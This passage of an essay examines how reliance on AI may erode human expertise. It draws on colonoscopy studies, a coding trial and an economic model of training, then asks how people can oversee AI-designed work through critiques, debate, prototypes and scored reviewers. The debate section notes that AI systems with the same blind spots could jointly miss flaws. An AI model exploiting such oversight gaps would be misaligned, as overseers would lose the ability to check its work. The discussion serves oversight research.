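*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) uses an economic model to show how this could happen even if no junior jobs disappear. In the model, people work first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up with that expert's level of skill. When machines take over some of the novices' routine tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. Those the best experts no longer need go to work for less skilled ones. Output rises immediately, but the next generation learns from worse teachers.

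For example, suppose the best expert has a skill of 10 and trains four novices, while a weaker expert with a skill of 6 trains two. The next generation's average skill is about 8.7. If automation moves two novices from the best expert to the weaker one, the average falls to about 7.3, although all six still have jobs.

Novices would pay to stay with the best expert, but in the model they have no savings and cannot borrow against skills that a lender could not verify or seize. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable.

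Automation can also have the opposite effect. If it saves the best expert enough time to run three projects at once, each with two novices, all six learn from that expert. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, but that evidence is about junior employment and doesn't show whom the affected workers later learned from. The model shows how skill could decline but doesn't estimate how much it has declined.

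Doctors provide more direct evidence. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent in the 648 examinations they did without the AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5).

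The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between them. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which could strongly affect what they found. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

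The doctors may have looked less carefully. They had almost 28 years' experience on average, so it seems unlikely that they forgot within three months what an adenoma looks like. Zhou mentions an earlier study in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. A change in attention may be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, but patients are no better off in the meantime.

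A later trial did not find the effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. This table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
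|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards. The less experienced doctors did better with the AI, but they showed no lasting improvement once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

The two studies do not flatly contradict each other, because the Norwegian trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres and so could have missed a decline in finding tiny ones. The trial was also small, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that discusses the Polish study but not the Norwegian trial, Sánchez (2026) concluded that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such harm is. The Norwegian result is a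 further reason not to assume that a few months of AI use will ruin an expert's skill.

People who are still learning may be at greater risk. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was especially large on questions about diagnosing errors, the skill an overseer most needs. The trial covered only one task, so it doesn't show what happens over a career. The article also describes a 2018 study in which accountants who had relied on automated software for over a decade could no longer do several routine tasks without it.

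### Critiques and debate

An overseer who can't find a flaw could ask another AI system to look for one. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a large program with subtle bugs. People are bad at finding these bugs, but they can much more easily decide whether something a model points out is a bug. Debate extends this by giving a second model a reason to answer the criticism.

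Such help should work best for flaws that someone can state and the overseer can check. A critic could have told the laser builders that their lead was too long, and a short calculation would have supported the claim. Experiments on debate have mostly used questions of this kind. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models argue about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent without any help. But the debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine, whereas a debate about an unbuilt machine has no such text to check claims against.

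A flaw that an expert only senses is harder to debate than one the expert can explain. The physicist who thought a band of grease looked too thin could not have said how thick it should be. In a debate, a critic who had only this kind of unease would probably lose to an opponent with reasons. Spangher and colleagues found something similar when they trained models to predict people's preferences. As they gave more weight to criteria stated in words, the models captured less of the preferences that nobody had put into words, but the reverse did not happen. Their data concerned texts, so this is only indirect evidence about machines, but an overseer who accepts only stated reasons may be discarding useful judgment.

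To get round this, the overseer can ask the critic for a probability instead of a reason. A critic with relevant experience might correctly put the chance of failure at 40 percent without being able to explain why. The overseer still needs some evidence that the critic's probabilities are accurate.

Critiques cannot reveal a condition that nobody has discovered, so two models could have debated the new Fogbank process for weeks without mentioning the impurity. The debate would have done harm if the overseer had taken their silence about it as reassurance.

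Even when the AI is right, people may not make good use of its advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76 percent on diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent. In other experiments, wrong suggestions from an AI made doctors less accurate, even those who had received training about AI. These doctors had far more practice in their field than the overseer in the argument, who may find it even harder to tell a good critique from a bad one.

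### Managers and regulators already do this

Managers and regulators have long overseen work they cannot do. A drug regulator does not need to be able to make a drug, and the director of a large scientific project cannot build every part of it. This is a strong objection to the claim that overseers must be builders.

But these overseers rarely rely on reading a design. Drug regulators require trials in patients, which test the drug itself. Managers look at people's past work and can ask a third engineer when two disagree. Google's AI chip team took a long time to trust AlphaChip's layouts, even though its members knew the work well.

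The objection therefore shows that an overseer can do without personal practice if tests or other practitioners are available. But AI could leave the overseer with no other practitioners to consult. If one company's system has designed thousands of devices and no person has designed any for years, the only second opinion may come from a similar system with the same blind spots.

### What might help

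The evidence is strongest for building something small first. The Soviet, British, French and Chinese programmes tested components for years, and their first complete weapons all worked. A small version can expose a problem that nobody thought to list, even if the overseer doesn't understand the design. But it can reveal only problems that the two versions share. LIGO's prototype did not use power recycling, so it could not show how much noise power recycling would add. Before approving the full design, the overseer should ask for a list of every difference between it and the small version that worked.

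Recording predictions before each test takes almost no effort. It prevents people from believing afterwards that they had expected the result, and it shows whose judgment deserves trust. The studies of AI research showed that this is practical, but no study has shown that it improves decisions about physical designs. It also takes time. It takes roughly 40 predictions to distinguish a reviewer who is right 70 percent of the time from one who is guessing, and a nuclear weapon usually went through fewer than ten tests.

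Once there is a record, an overseer can give more weight to the reviewers who have predicted best. If reviewers make independent mistakes and each is as accurate on good designs as on bad ones, the best weight for a reviewer who is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). A reviewer who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right 90 percent of the time gets about 2.2, which outweighs two who are right 70 percent of the time and get about 0.85 each. AI reviewers can be scored in the same way.

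The formula depends on a good record, and some projects produce hardly any record. Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives an example in which 100 people each make one part of an expensive product that launches only once. If the launch fails, each of them may never find out whether their part caused the failure.

The most obvious remedy is to keep reviewers who still build things themselves, but nobody has measured how much this helps. It would preserve a source of judgment outside the AI system, and the National Academies recommended prototypes for weapons designers for much the same reason. The scientists whom Hou and colleagues interviewed would welcome this remedy, because they wanted to keep doing the work themselves while AI kept records and watched for mistakes.

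Researchers also don't know how much building is enough. After AI arrived in the Polish clinics, the doctors still did nearly half of the examinations without it, yet their detection rate on those examinations fell. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it. An organisation that depends on its reviewers' skill should therefore give them time to practise and also measure how well they do without AI.
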